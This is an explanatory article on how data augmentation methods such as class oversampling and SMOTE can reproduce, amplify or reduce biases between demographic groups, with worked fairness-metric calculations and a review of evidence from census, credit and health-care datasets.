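# How data augmentation can reinforce dataset biases, and what supervision is needed to stop it

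## Data augmentation, dataset bias and the meaning of amplification

Data augmentation enlarges a machine-learning training set with examples made from those already in it. A hospital team with 2,000 labelled X-rays might add a slightly rotated version of each one, or fit a generative model to the 2,000 and add its output. Neither method adds new patients. If the original X-rays came mostly from men, or if the doctors who labelled them tended to miss a disease in women, the new examples are made from data with those faults. Augmentation can leave such a fault unchanged, strengthen it, weaken it, or add one that the original data did not have.

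Practitioners use augmentation because labelled data are expensive and sometimes unobtainable. *GeMix* (2025), a paper on medical images, reports that it is usually used when a dataset is small or imbalanced, or when a model fails on shifted or rotated images. Augmentation is also routine where data are plentiful. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), the top image classifiers distributed with the PyTorch software library train with four augmentation methods, including blending pairs of images and erasing random patches.

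### Four ways of making new examples

Class oversampling adds examples of a rare class until the classes are equal in size, regardless of which groups of people the examples come from. A bank with records of 1,000 honest payments and 10 fraudulent ones can do this by entering each fraudulent payment 100 times.

Interpolation blends two examples. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, places a new point on the line between a rare-class example and one of its nearest rare-class neighbours, so from frauds of $200 and $300 it might make one of $260. Mixup can also blend examples from different classes, in which case it blends their labels too. For inputs x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, the new input is λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and the new label is λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂. With λ = 0.7, blending a cat picture with a dog picture gives an image that is 70% cat in both its pixels and its label.

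Transformation alters a single example and keeps its label. Mirroring is label-preserving for photographs of buses, since a mirrored bus is still a bus, but not for a handwritten "b", which becomes a "d".

Generation means fitting a model to data and sampling new examples from the model. A company with 50 real customer complaints might ask a language model to write 500 more in the same style. For tables of records, a common choice is CTGAN, a generative adversarial network in which one neural network produces artificial records while another learns to tell them from real ones.

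Other papers classify augmentation differently. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025), a review, separates only transformation from synthesis, and counts both mixing and sampling from a learned distribution as synthesis. For tabular data, *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) distinguishes interpolation from deep generative models and places the Gaussian copula, a parametric formula for how features vary together, between them. The division into four is useful for studying bias because each kind rests on a different assumption. Copying assumes that the existing examples are good enough to count many times. Interpolation assumes that whatever lies between two examples is plausible. Transformation relies on someone's belief about which changes do not matter. Generation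 depends on what the generator has learned, sometimes from data that the practitioner has never seen.

*Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020), a study of why augmentation works, contains an early statement of the worry about bias. The researchers tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 223 on the larger ImageNet. A supply of distinct new images was essential. When the researchers altered each training image once and reused the same altered version throughout training, almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than training on the unaltered images. They also measured how much accuracy an already trained model loses on altered images, and called a small loss high "affinity". Among augmentations that were equally hard to fit, those with higher affinity gave better results.

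Affinity depends on what the model already gets right, so choosing augmentations by their success may favour the model's existing habits. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues warned that "augmentation may amplify biases in the data or model", because of this dependence and because augmentation reuses the same data. They did not test this and left the question to later work.

### Three biases in the source data

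The word "bias" covers several faults that need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more smiles on women than on men. She adds pictures of women until the dataset has as many women as men, and performance on women improves. Her colleague has trained a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it predicts that few women are suitable. He also adds data on more women, but the predictions don't change, because the ratings are only a proxy for qualification and the new ones come from the same source.

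The smile detector's training data had too few examples of a group, a problem Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. About 45% of the images in ImageNet came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on them did worse on bridegrooms photographed in Pakistan or India than on those from North America and Western Europe. Accurate sampling doesn't prevent this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a faithful sample, and the model may still be unreliable for it.

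Scarcity harms a group partly by giving it less weight in training. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analyse a classifier that applies one rule to two groups. If a woman with certain features is more likely to be a true positive than a man with the same features, a rule fitted mostly to men sets her probability too low, however large the sample. Under the conditions of their theorem, the gap in detection grows at least in proportion to the majority's share above one half. Changing the groups' weights can help, and augmentation is one way to change them.

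It cannot supply the variety that the smile-detector engineer got from new photographs. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, studied predictions of death in hospital among heart-failure patients. One of their two sources, a Boston hospital database, had 29,614 hospitalisations of white patients and 45 of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. One method they tried was to copy records from the smaller group until it was as large as the larger one, which here means entering each of the 45 records about 658 times. Only about six of the 45 ended in death, so the model still has only those six deaths from which to learn to predict death in that group.

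The hiring data had wrong or prejudiced labels. Suresh and Guttag treat this as measurement bias, which means using a poor proxy for the thing of interest. Their other examples are using arrests to measure crime and painkiller prescriptions to measure pain. Any augmentation that keeps or blends existing labels carries the error into the new examples, and balancing the numbers of men and women does not remove it.

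A third fault is an association between group and label, which can exist even when every label is correct. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women, so a model trained on an accurate set of their photographs learns to associate the job with men. Whether the model should repeat this association is a question about values. Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model should carry. Careless sampling can produce the same pattern without a historical cause. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that unrepresentative data may contain correlations between a sensitive characteristic and other relevant features that look the same as those from historical bias. Duplicating an entire dataset leaves the association unchanged, while adding examples to selected combinations of group and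 label changes it.

Real datasets often have more than one of these faults. A minority group may have both few examples and harsher labels. Adding more of its examples then makes the model more confident in the harsh labels.

### Measuring a gap between groups

We have to measure a bias before we can say it has grown. The usual measures compare groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race by which people should not be disadvantaged. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which presents a software toolkit from IBM, gives definitions that subtract the rate for the historically advantaged group from the rate for the disadvantaged one, so a negative difference means that the disadvantaged group does worse.

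In a hypothetical example, a lender's model decides on loan applications from 100 men and 100 women. Approval is the favourable prediction, and a "true positive" is an approved applicant who would repay.

| | Men who would repay | Men who would default | Women who would repay | Women who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| Refused | 12 | 32 | 16 | 54 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

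The statistical parity difference is the difference between the groups in the share of people the model approves, whether or not they would repay. Disparate impact is the ratio of those two shares. The equal opportunity difference is the difference between the groups in the true positive rate (also called recall), which is the share approved among people who would repay. The average odds difference is the mean of that difference and the difference in the false positive rate, which is the share approved among people who would default.

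| Measure | Calculation, women compared with men | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 30/100 − 56/100 | −0.26 |
| Disparate impact | 0.30 ÷ 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 24/40 − 48/60 | −0.20 |
| Average odds difference | mean of −0.20 and (6/60 − 8/40) | −0.15 |

A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means equality. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, gives 0.8 as the typical threshold for the ratio. The lender's ratio of 0.54 is well below that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) connects comparing selection rates with the "four-fifths rule" in the United States.

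These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. In the example, 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay, so a lender who made no mistakes would have an equal opportunity difference of 0 and a statistical parity difference of −0.20. Which figure matters depends on whether source biases have made the repayment records unreliable. The average odds difference can also hide unequal treatment. A true positive rate difference of −0.10 and a false positive rate difference of +0.10 average to 0, even though the model treats the groups differently in both respects.

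### Two baselines for amplification

A model reproduces a bias when its gap equals an earlier gap, and amplifies it when its gap is larger in the same direction. It introduces a bias when there was no earlier gap, or when the earlier gap was in the opposite direction. If augmentation moves a difference from −0.05 to +0.10, it has removed a bias against one group and introduced one against the other. *FairlyUncertain* generally reports absolute values, which alone would not show this change of direction.

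All three terms need a baseline, and the literature uses two. The older one is the association in the training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a model that names the activity in a photograph and the person performing it. They defined an activity's bias towards women as the number of its images showing a woman divided by the number showing a woman or a man. For cooking, this share was 66% in the training labels and 84% in the model's predictions. Their measure of amplification subtracts the training share from the predicted share wherever the training share exceeds 1/G, where G is the number of groups, and averages over activities. Amplification was 0.050 across the activities in this dataset. It was higher, at 0.072, among the activities with the strongest associations, those in which one sex had at least 70% of the training images.

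*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found that this measure can have the wrong sign. COCO, another image collection, has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, which is less than their share of the whole collection, so ovens are associated with women. The measure treats the 56% as a link between ovens and men. When the trained model strengthened the association between ovens and women, the measure therefore recorded a fall in bias of 0.10.

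Two kinds of error were also confused. The model too often labeled the person beside a keyboard a man, but it predicted keyboards too seldom in pictures of men. The rise in the predicted share of men in keyboard pictures, from 70% to 83%, can be mistaken for a sign that the model assigned keyboards to men too often.

The replacement by Wang and Russakovsky separates these directions. To measure how a person's group affects the predicted task, one takes for each group a and task t the change

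Δ = P(model predicts t | group a) − P(t is the true label | group a).

The change keeps its sign if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, and otherwise its sign is reversed. The measure is the average of these signed changes over all pairs. If the lender's training data have the same repayment rates as the table, approvals fall short of repayments by 0.04 for men and 0.10 for women. Repayment occurs with men more often than it would by chance and with women less often, so men contribute −0.04 and women +0.10, and the average is 0.03. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English-language learners, uses a simpler, related measure, the gap in predictions minus the gap in labels, which here is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06. By both measures, the lender's model amplifies the association in its data.

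*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that removing amplification in this sense only reduces bias to the level already in the training set. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge this limit. In COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they found almost no amplification at nearly all thresholds, but a large gap in false positives between two racial groups at every realistic threshold. When labels come from skewed arrest records, a model's agreement with them is not evidence that it is fair.

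Augmentation also changes the training data and so moves the baseline, which makes amplification harder to measure. Suppose the lender adds examples until half the men and half the women in the training set are repayers, with equal numbers of each sex. The new model then approves 55% of men and 45% of women. In the measure of Zhao and colleagues, no share exceeds one half, so the measure has nothing to average. In the directional measure, neither group has more repayers than chance would give, so both signs flip. The contributions of −0.05 for men and +0.05 for women then cancel, and the ten-point gap counts as zero amplification. *DPA* (2024) instead compares how well an auxiliary model can predict the label from the group in the data and in the predictions. This kind of comparison can still detect a gap that the balanced data did not contain.

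The other baseline is the same model trained without augmentation, which isolates the effect of augmentation. From here on, "bias amplification" means that a stated measure of bias is larger when a model is trained with augmentation than when the same model is trained without it. We explicitly label comparisons with the training-data association as such.

Comparisons of this kind often favour augmentation. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports a disease classifier's scores in ten groups defined by sex and age, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The worst group scored 0.17 with 58,499 real image slices alone and 0.33 once the researchers added 40,000 demographically balanced synthetic ones. The average across groups also rose, but only with about 20,000 or more real slices. In *To do(x) or not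 to do(x)* (2026), which used synthetic images to counteract a correlation between disease and sex, the model without augmentation often had the widest gap between its best-served and worst-served groups.

The comparison depends, however, on what is kept the same. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analysed ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large coefficients, and found that there may be a best penalty or training time for avoiding amplification. Augmentation restrains a model much as this penalty does. If a team adds augmentation and leaves every other setting alone, the difference it measures may therefore reflect a change in how strongly the model is restrained overall. Tuning both versions by the same procedure is safer.

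Decision thresholds matter at least as much. Wang and Russakovsky cut the amplification that Zhao and colleagues had measured on COCO from 0.040 to 0.001 without retraining, by adjusting the threshold so that the model predicted "man" as often as men occurred. Kumar and Rose found the same effect with augmentation. In one set of models, copying and reweighting improved recall for some racial groups by up to 3 percentage points at a fixed threshold of 50%, but the gain disappeared when they chose thresholds for accuracy on the training data. Augmentation often changes the proportion of positive examples, and with it the general level of the scores, so a result at a single fixed threshold is weak evidence that augmentation either increases or reduces bias.

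Random variation between training runs can also look like an effect of augmentation. Models that differ only in their random initialization tend to have similar accuracy but rather different fairness scores, so comparing one run with augmentation to one run without it provides very little evidence about what augmentation did. In a survey of fairness papers at prominent machine-learning conferences, Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 gave no error bars for their fairness results.

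### Two hard cases

Suppose that augmentation raises the lender's true positive rate from 0.80 to 0.90 for men and from 0.60 to 0.65 for women. Creditworthy applicants of both sexes now have a better chance of a loan, but the equal opportunity difference has gone from −0.20 to −0.25. This is amplification under the definition, and the label seems right because men, who were already ahead, gained more. But the lender should not necessarily go back to the old model. If the model looked for tumours instead of creditworthy borrowers, going back would mean missing more tumours in both women and men. Conversely, if the rate for men fell to 0.62 and the rate for women stayed at 0.60, the gap would nearly vanish but nobody would be better off. Amplification describes only the change in the gap, so a reader also needs each group's rates to judge whether the change was worth having.

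In the other hard case, a stricter lender approves 20% of men and 10% of women. After augmentation, it approves 40% of men and 24% of women. Disparate impact improves from 0.50 to 0.60, but the statistical parity difference worsens from −0.10 to −0.16, because the approval rate for women grew by a larger factor while the rate for men grew by more percentage points.

Calculation cannot settle which of the two is the real bias, and the ratio even depends on which outcome one counts. Refusals fell from 80% to 60% for men and from 90% to 76% for women, so women were 1.13 times as likely as men to be refused before augmentation and 1.27 times as likely after it. The ratio therefore moved away from equality for refusals, although it moved towards equality for approvals. The difference between the groups is the same size whichever outcome one counts, which is a reason to prefer it when both rates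 are changing, though a legal test may require the ratio. The definition requires a *stated* measure because a team that picks its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that improved.

### Two meanings of supervision

Stopping augmentation from reinforcing bias takes supervision, a word with two senses that are easy to confuse. In machine learning, it usually means labels supplied to an algorithm. The important labels for bias are group labels, which record either an example's protected group or its combination of class and spurious feature (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide it). With group labels, a program can count the women among the repayers, add examples to groups that have few, and compute every measure in the table above.

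The other sense of supervision is human judgement about whether the assessors' ratings were fair, whether a mirrored image is still correctly labelled, and whether the model should learn a particular association. The engineer with the hiring data had all the group labels he needed, but he also needed someone to ask where the ratings came from.

Both senses appear in Kumar and Rose's work. They used patients' recorded race and ethnicity to decide which records to multiply and to check the results, but withheld that information from their prediction models. In the Boston data, 3,485 hospitalisations had race or ethnicity recorded as other or unknown. A program that balances groups would have multiplied these records like those of any other group. The researchers kept the records but chose not to multiply them, because "unknown" was not a population whose care they were trying to improve.

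## Oversampling a rare class without regard to group

A model meant to predict a rare event can look accurate without ever predicting it. If 1% of patients have a complication, a model that calls everyone low-risk is right 99% of the time. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) gives this example to explain why many teams rebalance their training data, often by oversampling the rare class.

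SMOTE is the best-known way to oversample a rare class without simply copying examples. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the 2002 paper introducing it. They also examined a random sample of 289 applications of resampling, most of which used plain SMOTE. In 137 of the 289, the model was meant to inform a decision about a person, such as a patient, a borrower or a student. Yet random copying and SMOTE both balance only the classes, regardless of how that affects the groups within them.

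### Copies and in-between points

The Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, is used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Fairness researchers treat a prediction of high income as the favourable one. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) reports that high earners make up 24% of the rows, and that men are 86% of high earners and 60% of low earners. In 10,000 rows with these proportions, there are 2,064 high-earning men, 336 high-earning women, 4,560 low-earning men and 3,040 low-earning women.

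Random oversampling copies rows from the rare class until both classes are the same size. Here there are 2,400 high earners and 7,600 low earners, so it draws 5,200 high-earner rows at random and adds the copies to the data. It draws with replacement, so the same person can be copied more than once. Each high earner then appears in the training set a little over three times on average.

SMOTE fills the same shortfall with new rows. It takes a high earner x_i, finds that person's nearest neighbours among the other high earners (five of them in the original method), and picks one neighbour x_j at random. It then draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and computes

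x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i).

The new row gets the high-income label. Suppose x_i is a woman of 40 who works 40 hours a week, x_j is a man of 50 who works 50 hours, and λ is 0.4. The new row has an age of 44 and a work week of 44 hours. If the data record men as 1 and women as 0, the new row's value for sex is 0.4.

SMOTE includes sex when it measures distance, so a woman's nearest neighbours will often be women, but this isn't guaranteed. SMOTE-NC, a version for data with categories, avoids fractional values for sex by giving the new row the most common category among the neighbours. Among high earners in Adult, some new rows made from women could therefore be recorded as men. In medicine, *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a re-evaluation of published clinical prediction tasks, warns that the same blending can produce combinations of laboratory values that no real patient could have. Random copying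 avoids this problem, but it shows the model the same few real patients repeatedly, which makes overfitting more likely.

### Equal classes, unequal groups

Random oversampling copies high earners regardless of sex, so about 86% of the 5,200 new rows are of men (4,472 men and 728 women).

| | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 2,064 | 336 | 6,536 | 1,064 |
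| Low earners | 4,560 | 3,040 | 4,560 | 3,040 |
| Share who are high earners | 31.2% | 10.0% | 58.9% | 25.9% |
| Odds of being a high earner | 0.453 | 0.111 | 1.433 | 0.350 |

The gap between the sexes has grown from 21 points to 33, and women have fallen from 34% of the rows to 27%. Oversampling to reduce the imbalance between classes has made the imbalance between the sexes worse.

The same thing happened when Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, balanced a set of Portuguese bank-marketing records by random oversampling. The procedure added 11,788 customers who had taken up the bank's offer, and only 15% of these came from the disadvantaged group. In general, oversampling moves a group's share of the data towards its share of the rare class, so a group that is over-represented in the rare class gains share. When the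 rare class is loan defaulters, this does not help the group, because every row it gains carries the unfavourable label.

However, not every comparison of the Adult figures shows a growing disparity. Oversampling raises the ratio of women's high-earning rate to men's from 0.32 to 0.44, so by this measure the training data become more equal. The odds ratio does not change, because a man's odds of being a high earner are 4.1 times a woman's both before and after oversampling.

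If a and b are the numbers of high-earning men and women, and c and d are the numbers of low-earning men and women, the odds ratio is (a/c) ÷ (b/d), or ad/bc. Oversampling the high earners by a factor k turns a into ka and b into kb, and the k cancels, so the ratio stays the same. Removing low earners at random also preserves the ratio, because it multiplies c and d by a common factor. In a single run the draws may favour one sex slightly, but only by chance. SMOTE approximately preserves the ratio, provided that the new rows made from women still count as women.

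With the odds ratio fixed, the gap in percentage points depends only on how common high earners are overall. It is small when nearly everyone is in the same class and large when the classes are about equal. In Adult the gap is at most 34 points, when 67% of men and 33% of women are high earners. Equalising the classes brings the rates almost exactly to those values.

This can also happen when the rare class is the unfavourable one. For example, a lender might have 1,000 past borrowers of each sex, of whom 900 men and 800 women repaid. If the lender oversamples the defaulters until there are as many of them as repayers, the repayment rates in the training data become 61% for men and 41% for women. The gap doubles from 10 percentage points to 20, while the odds ratio stays at 2.25.

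So class oversampling adds no information about how sex relates to income. Only a procedure that treats men and women in the same class differently can change the odds ratio. Class oversampling does raise the rare class's overall share of the data, so a model trained on the new data may still make very different decisions from one trained on the original.

### What happened to trained models

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on real predictions. They split each dataset into five parts, augmented only the training data, and evaluated on rows in their original proportions. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds and reported the medians. The table gives their results for sex in the Adult dataset, with gaps as absolute values.

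| Model and training data | False positive rate | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, original | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression, random oversampling | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Logistic regression, SMOTE | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine, original | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
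| Random forest, original | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Oversampling greatly amplified bias on both measures for logistic regression and the support vector machine. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, hardly changed.

Class oversampling with SMOTE usually widened the gap between groups in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, but the results are more mixed than their conclusion that SMOTE "consistently increases bias scores". They tried three kinds of model on five combinations of dataset and protected attribute, including race in Adult and both sex and race in COMPAS. The equal opportunity difference rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons and fell in four. The statistical parity difference also rose in 11, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The choice of model mattered a great deal, as three of the four falls in equal opportunity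 difference came from random forests.

The reported figures for average odds difference are unreliable. For logistic regression, the measure falls from 0.12 to 0.08 under random oversampling, which would suggest that the model became fairer. But the gap in true positive rates after oversampling is 0.34, so an average of 0.08 would require the model to mistake low-earning women for high earners 18 percentage points more often than it does low-earning men. At Adult's base rates, the model would then give the favourable prediction to about 36% of each sex, and the statistical parity difference would be close to 0 instead of 0.35. Medians from repeated runs need not agree exactly, but this mismatch is far too large to explain that way. The other columns imply an average odds difference of about 0.18 before oversampling and 0.29 after it, so this measure probably got worse too. The figures for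 disparate impact have a similar problem, and it is safer to rely on neither set.

Random oversampling raised overall recall from 0.42 to 0.74. Combined with the gaps between men and women, this implies that the share of high earners the model correctly identified rose from about 45% to 79% among men and from about 21% to 45% among women. The share more than doubled for women, but their gap with men widened in percentage points.

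### Would a lower threshold have done the same?

Chakraborty and colleagues say the gaps widen because balancing distorts the proportions of protected groups. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on equal classes predicts the rare class more often. Lowering the original model's decision threshold has the same effect.

For logistic regression, the equivalence is exact if the model is well specified and we ignore chance variation in the resampling. The model assumes that the logarithm of the odds that a person is a high earner equals a weighted sum of the person's features plus a constant, called the intercept. It is well specified if that assumption is true. Random oversampling multiplies the number of high earners by k and, apart from chance, leaves the mix of people within each class unchanged, so the odds of high income rise by the factor k for every combination of features. The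 intercept therefore rises by ln k, and the weights don't change. The weight on sex and the odds ratio both stay the same because the odds for men and women are multiplied by the same factor.

*Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021) states this result for samples drawn from the two classes at unequal rates, and notes that changing the intercept is equivalent to changing the threshold. *Dealing with Class Imbalance using Thresholding* (2016) also treats resampling and cost-weighting in linear classifiers as forms of threshold adjustment.

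In Adult, k is 7,600/2,400, or 3.17. The oversampled model predicts high income when its odds exceed 1, which happens when the original odds exceed 1/3.17, or a probability of 0.24. Oversampling to equality and using the usual threshold of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to training on the original data and using a threshold of 0.24, the share of high earners in that data.

A demonstration notebook for AIF360, the IBM fairness toolkit, measures the gap in an unaugmented model at about that threshold. It trains a logistic regression on Adult without resampling, using only race, sex, age and years of education. It then picks the threshold with the best average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 0.267. On held-out data, the statistical parity difference at this threshold is −0.36 between women and men and −0.23 between the two racial groups. The corresponding gaps for Chakraborty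 and colleagues' logistic regression with SMOTE are 0.33 and 0.23, and random oversampling gave 0.35 for sex.

An unaugmented model can therefore have a gap just as wide. This suggests that the threshold accounts for most of the effect, but the evidence is weak because the notebook's model has fewer features and its gap may already have been wide at 0.5. Another AIF360 notebook, with the same features and a different random split, reports an average odds difference of −0.27 at the default threshold, against −0.33 at 0.267. The lower threshold widened the gap here, but not by much. A decisive test would be to train the same model on Adult with and without oversampling and compare the two versions at every threshold.

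If the threshold is responsible, the gap between the sexes should widen most in the models that became most likely to predict high income. Chakraborty and colleagues' results on Adult roughly fit this. SMOTE more than tripled the false positive rates of the logistic regression and the support vector machine, and their gaps grew sharply. It raised the random forest's false positive rate by only one point, and the forest's gap did not grow. This may be because SMOTE puts its new examples between existing high earners, so a flexible model can change its predictions only there, while a linear model has to change them everywhere.

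Intharah and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy when they compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six kinds of model. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the pairings on a measure that combines the true positive and true negative rates at a fixed threshold. It did better in only 49.7% on the area under the ROC curve, which measures only how well a model ranks cases, regardless of threshold. With the two strongest conventional models, tuning the threshold on the training data did better than SMOTE even on the first measure.

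The change in threshold does not explain the whole effect of oversampling. About 45% of the defendants in COMPAS reoffended, so equalising the classes is like moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45. Yet SMOTE raised the statistical parity difference between the sexes by 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the model. Random variation or the synthetic points may be responsible. Real models are also never perfectly specified, and a model that cannot fit both sexes well will favour the fit for men even more when their share of the rows rises from 66% to 73%. Ma and colleagues analysed this mechanism.

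*Continuous Fair SMOTE* (2025) reports that a version of SMOTE for streaming data that balances only classes is prone to "significantly exacerbating issues of unfairness". But the paper mainly compares it with a version that also balances groups, which is better evidence that group labels help than that balancing classes makes unfairness worse.

Whether oversampling or the threshold is to blame matters to the team choosing a remedy, though not to a high-earning woman whom the model overlooks. Under the definition used here, a logistic regression whose gap rises from 0.21 to 0.35 at a fixed threshold has amplified bias. But if the team stops oversampling and lowers the threshold to find as many high earners as the oversampled model did, most of the gap is likely to return. A model's gap can change with the threshold. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) varied the threshold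 from 0.3 to 0.7 and found that the gaps between groups changed too, even in existing models trained under a fairness constraint.

Few teams make the comparison that would distinguish between the two explanations. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications in full, and only nine included a model with class weights or a tuned threshold.

Adult is also an odd dataset to rely on so heavily. *Retiring Adult* (2021) calls the $50,000 cut-off "idiosyncratic" and notes that almost all the women and Black people in the data fall below it. Its reconstruction of the dataset includes actual incomes, which allowed the cut-off to vary between $6,000 and $70,000, and how well different fairness methods worked depended on the cut-off. High earners are a rare class only because the cut-off is well above the typical income. If it were set at the median, the two classes would be the same size and class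 oversampling would do nothing.

### Evidence from credit and health care

*Measuring fairness of synthetic oversampling on credit datasets* (2023) examined statistical parity and equal opportunity differences by gender in four credit datasets. Synthetic oversampling affected fairness more in weak classifiers than in strong ones, which fits the contrast between logistic regression and the random forest in Adult. The paper recommends caution because oversampling may amplify bias or even create it.

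In *Analyzing Data Bias through Data Augmentation* (2025), Porphirio, dos Santos and colleagues ran a more artificial experiment with data on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, about 22% of whom defaulted. They enlarged only one group of defaulters, single women with a high-school education. The training data had 154 of these women among its 21,000 customers, and one version of the experiment increased that number to about 5,000.

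The linear models began to predict default for women much more often. With SMOTE, the worst of them, a simple neural network, had a gap between the sexes of 0.24 in predicted defaults and 0.26 in true positive rates. In logistic regression, having a high-school education rose from 27th to second in feature importance. Gradient-boosted trees and a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary stayed stable.

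This deliberately changes the odds ratio between groups, so it is not class oversampling. It is relevant here only because it shows how strongly linear models respond to lopsided additions. It also does not establish that support vector machines are safe, since the one that Chakraborty and colleagues trained on Adult had the largest increase.

The evidence from health care is more favourable. Intharah and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for studies comparing models trained with and without oversampling. Five measured a disparity between groups. Four reported smaller disparities after oversampling, and the fifth found mixed effects. Five studies from one field are too few to settle the question, and Intharah and colleagues also call it unsettled. AI systems screened each record once, based on its title and abstract. The criteria also allowed oversampling that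 used group labels, so some of the improvement may come from studies that did this.

The same doubt applies to a result reported in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a systematic review. In that study, by Jackson, Yan and Malin, "prevalence-based oversampling" cut a racial gap in missed diagnoses by 74.7%. If the method equalised prevalence within each racial group, the improvement came from using group labels.

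Even if all five health studies had ignored group membership, they would not contradict the Adult results, because a lower threshold can widen or narrow a gap in recall depending on each group's initial recall. In Adult, the original logistic regression found under half of the high-earning men and about a fifth of the women, so recall had plenty of room to rise for both groups, and it rose more for men. If a screening test already found 80% of sick men and 65% of sick women, and a lower threshold raised these to 95% and 90%, the gap would shrink from 15 points to 5, because recall cannot exceed 100% and men had less room to improve. Medical models built to miss few cases are more likely to start with high recall.

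Oversampling sometimes affects nearly all groups in the same way. *The prediction of all-cause mortality in end-stage kidney disease patients* (2026) compared gradient-boosted trees trained on original and oversampled data. Oversampling lowered overall sensitivity by 2.73% and raised specificity by 6.20%, and both measures changed in the same directions for almost every subgroup of patients, as one would expect from a shift in the threshold. The disparities may still have changed, since the size of the effect can differ between groups.

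### Probabilities that are wrong by different amounts

The medical evidence is much less favorable to oversampling when a doctor uses the predicted probability itself. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the event. Oversampling until the classes are equal makes the event far too common in the training data, so the model overstates the risk. In the PubMed search by Intharah and colleagues, nine of the 14 studies that measured calibration found it worse after oversampling, four found no harm and one found mixed effects.

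Oversampling can make a model's probabilities less accurate than giving every patient the same probability. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* (2026), 11.4% of patients had the disease, and SMOTE raised the Brier score of a logistic regression, which is the average squared error of its probabilities, from 0.076 to 0.130. Giving every patient a probability of 11.4% would have scored about 0.10. The model with SMOTE could still be useful for ranking patients.

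Studies disagree about whether resampling improves ranking enough to justify the harm to calibration. *Tipping the Balance* found that resampling hardly changed how well clinical models ranked patients and often made calibration substantially worse. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which compared two kinds of tree ensemble on five datasets, considers SMOTE's harm to calibration small and usually outweighed by its gains in ranking. It also found that the harm grew steadily as the oversampling became more aggressive.

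A uniform error in the odds produces unequal errors in the probabilities. A model trained on the oversampled Adult data with sex as its only input would predict a 58.9% chance of high income for men, when the true rate is 31.2%, and a 25.9% chance for women, when the true rate is 10.0%. The error in percentage points is larger for men, at 28 against 16, but the prediction for women is 2.6 times the true rate, compared with 1.9 times for men.

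In a clinic, the effect of this error on each group depends on how many of its members are pushed over the treatment threshold. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the team has oversampled by the same factor of 3.17. A patient whose true risk is 7.3% now has a predicted risk of 20%, so everyone with a true risk between 7.3% and 20% gets a treatment that the clinic's rule would have withheld if the predictions were accurate. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men fall in that range, women are overtreated at three times the rate of men, even though the model multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor.

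With random copying and a well-specified logistic regression, dividing the predicted odds by 3.17 restores the correct probabilities for both sexes. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that this kind of correction works after random removal of common cases but fails after SMOTE, because SMOTE also distorts the distribution of features within the rare class.

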